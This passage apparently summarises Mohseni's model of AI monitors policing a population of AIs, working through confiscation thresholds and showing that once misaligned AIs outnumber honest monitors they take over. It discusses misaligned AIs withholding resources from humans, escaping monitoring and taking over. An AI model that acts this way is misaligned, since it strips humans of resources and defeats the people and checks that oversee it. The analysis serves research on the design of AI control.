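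Someone would also have to enforce the promises. If the enforcers are other AIs, their goals matter. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 20 per cent of their resources and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, they have to take more than 40 per cent of each caught AI's resources, or misaligned AIs will spread faster than aligned ones.

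Monitors drawn from the population they watch become less reliable as more of it becomes misaligned. Suppose they catch half of the misaligned AIs at first and take 80 per cent of their resources. This keeps misaligned AIs from spreading while they are rare. But once more than half of the population is misaligned, too few honest monitors remain and the misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.
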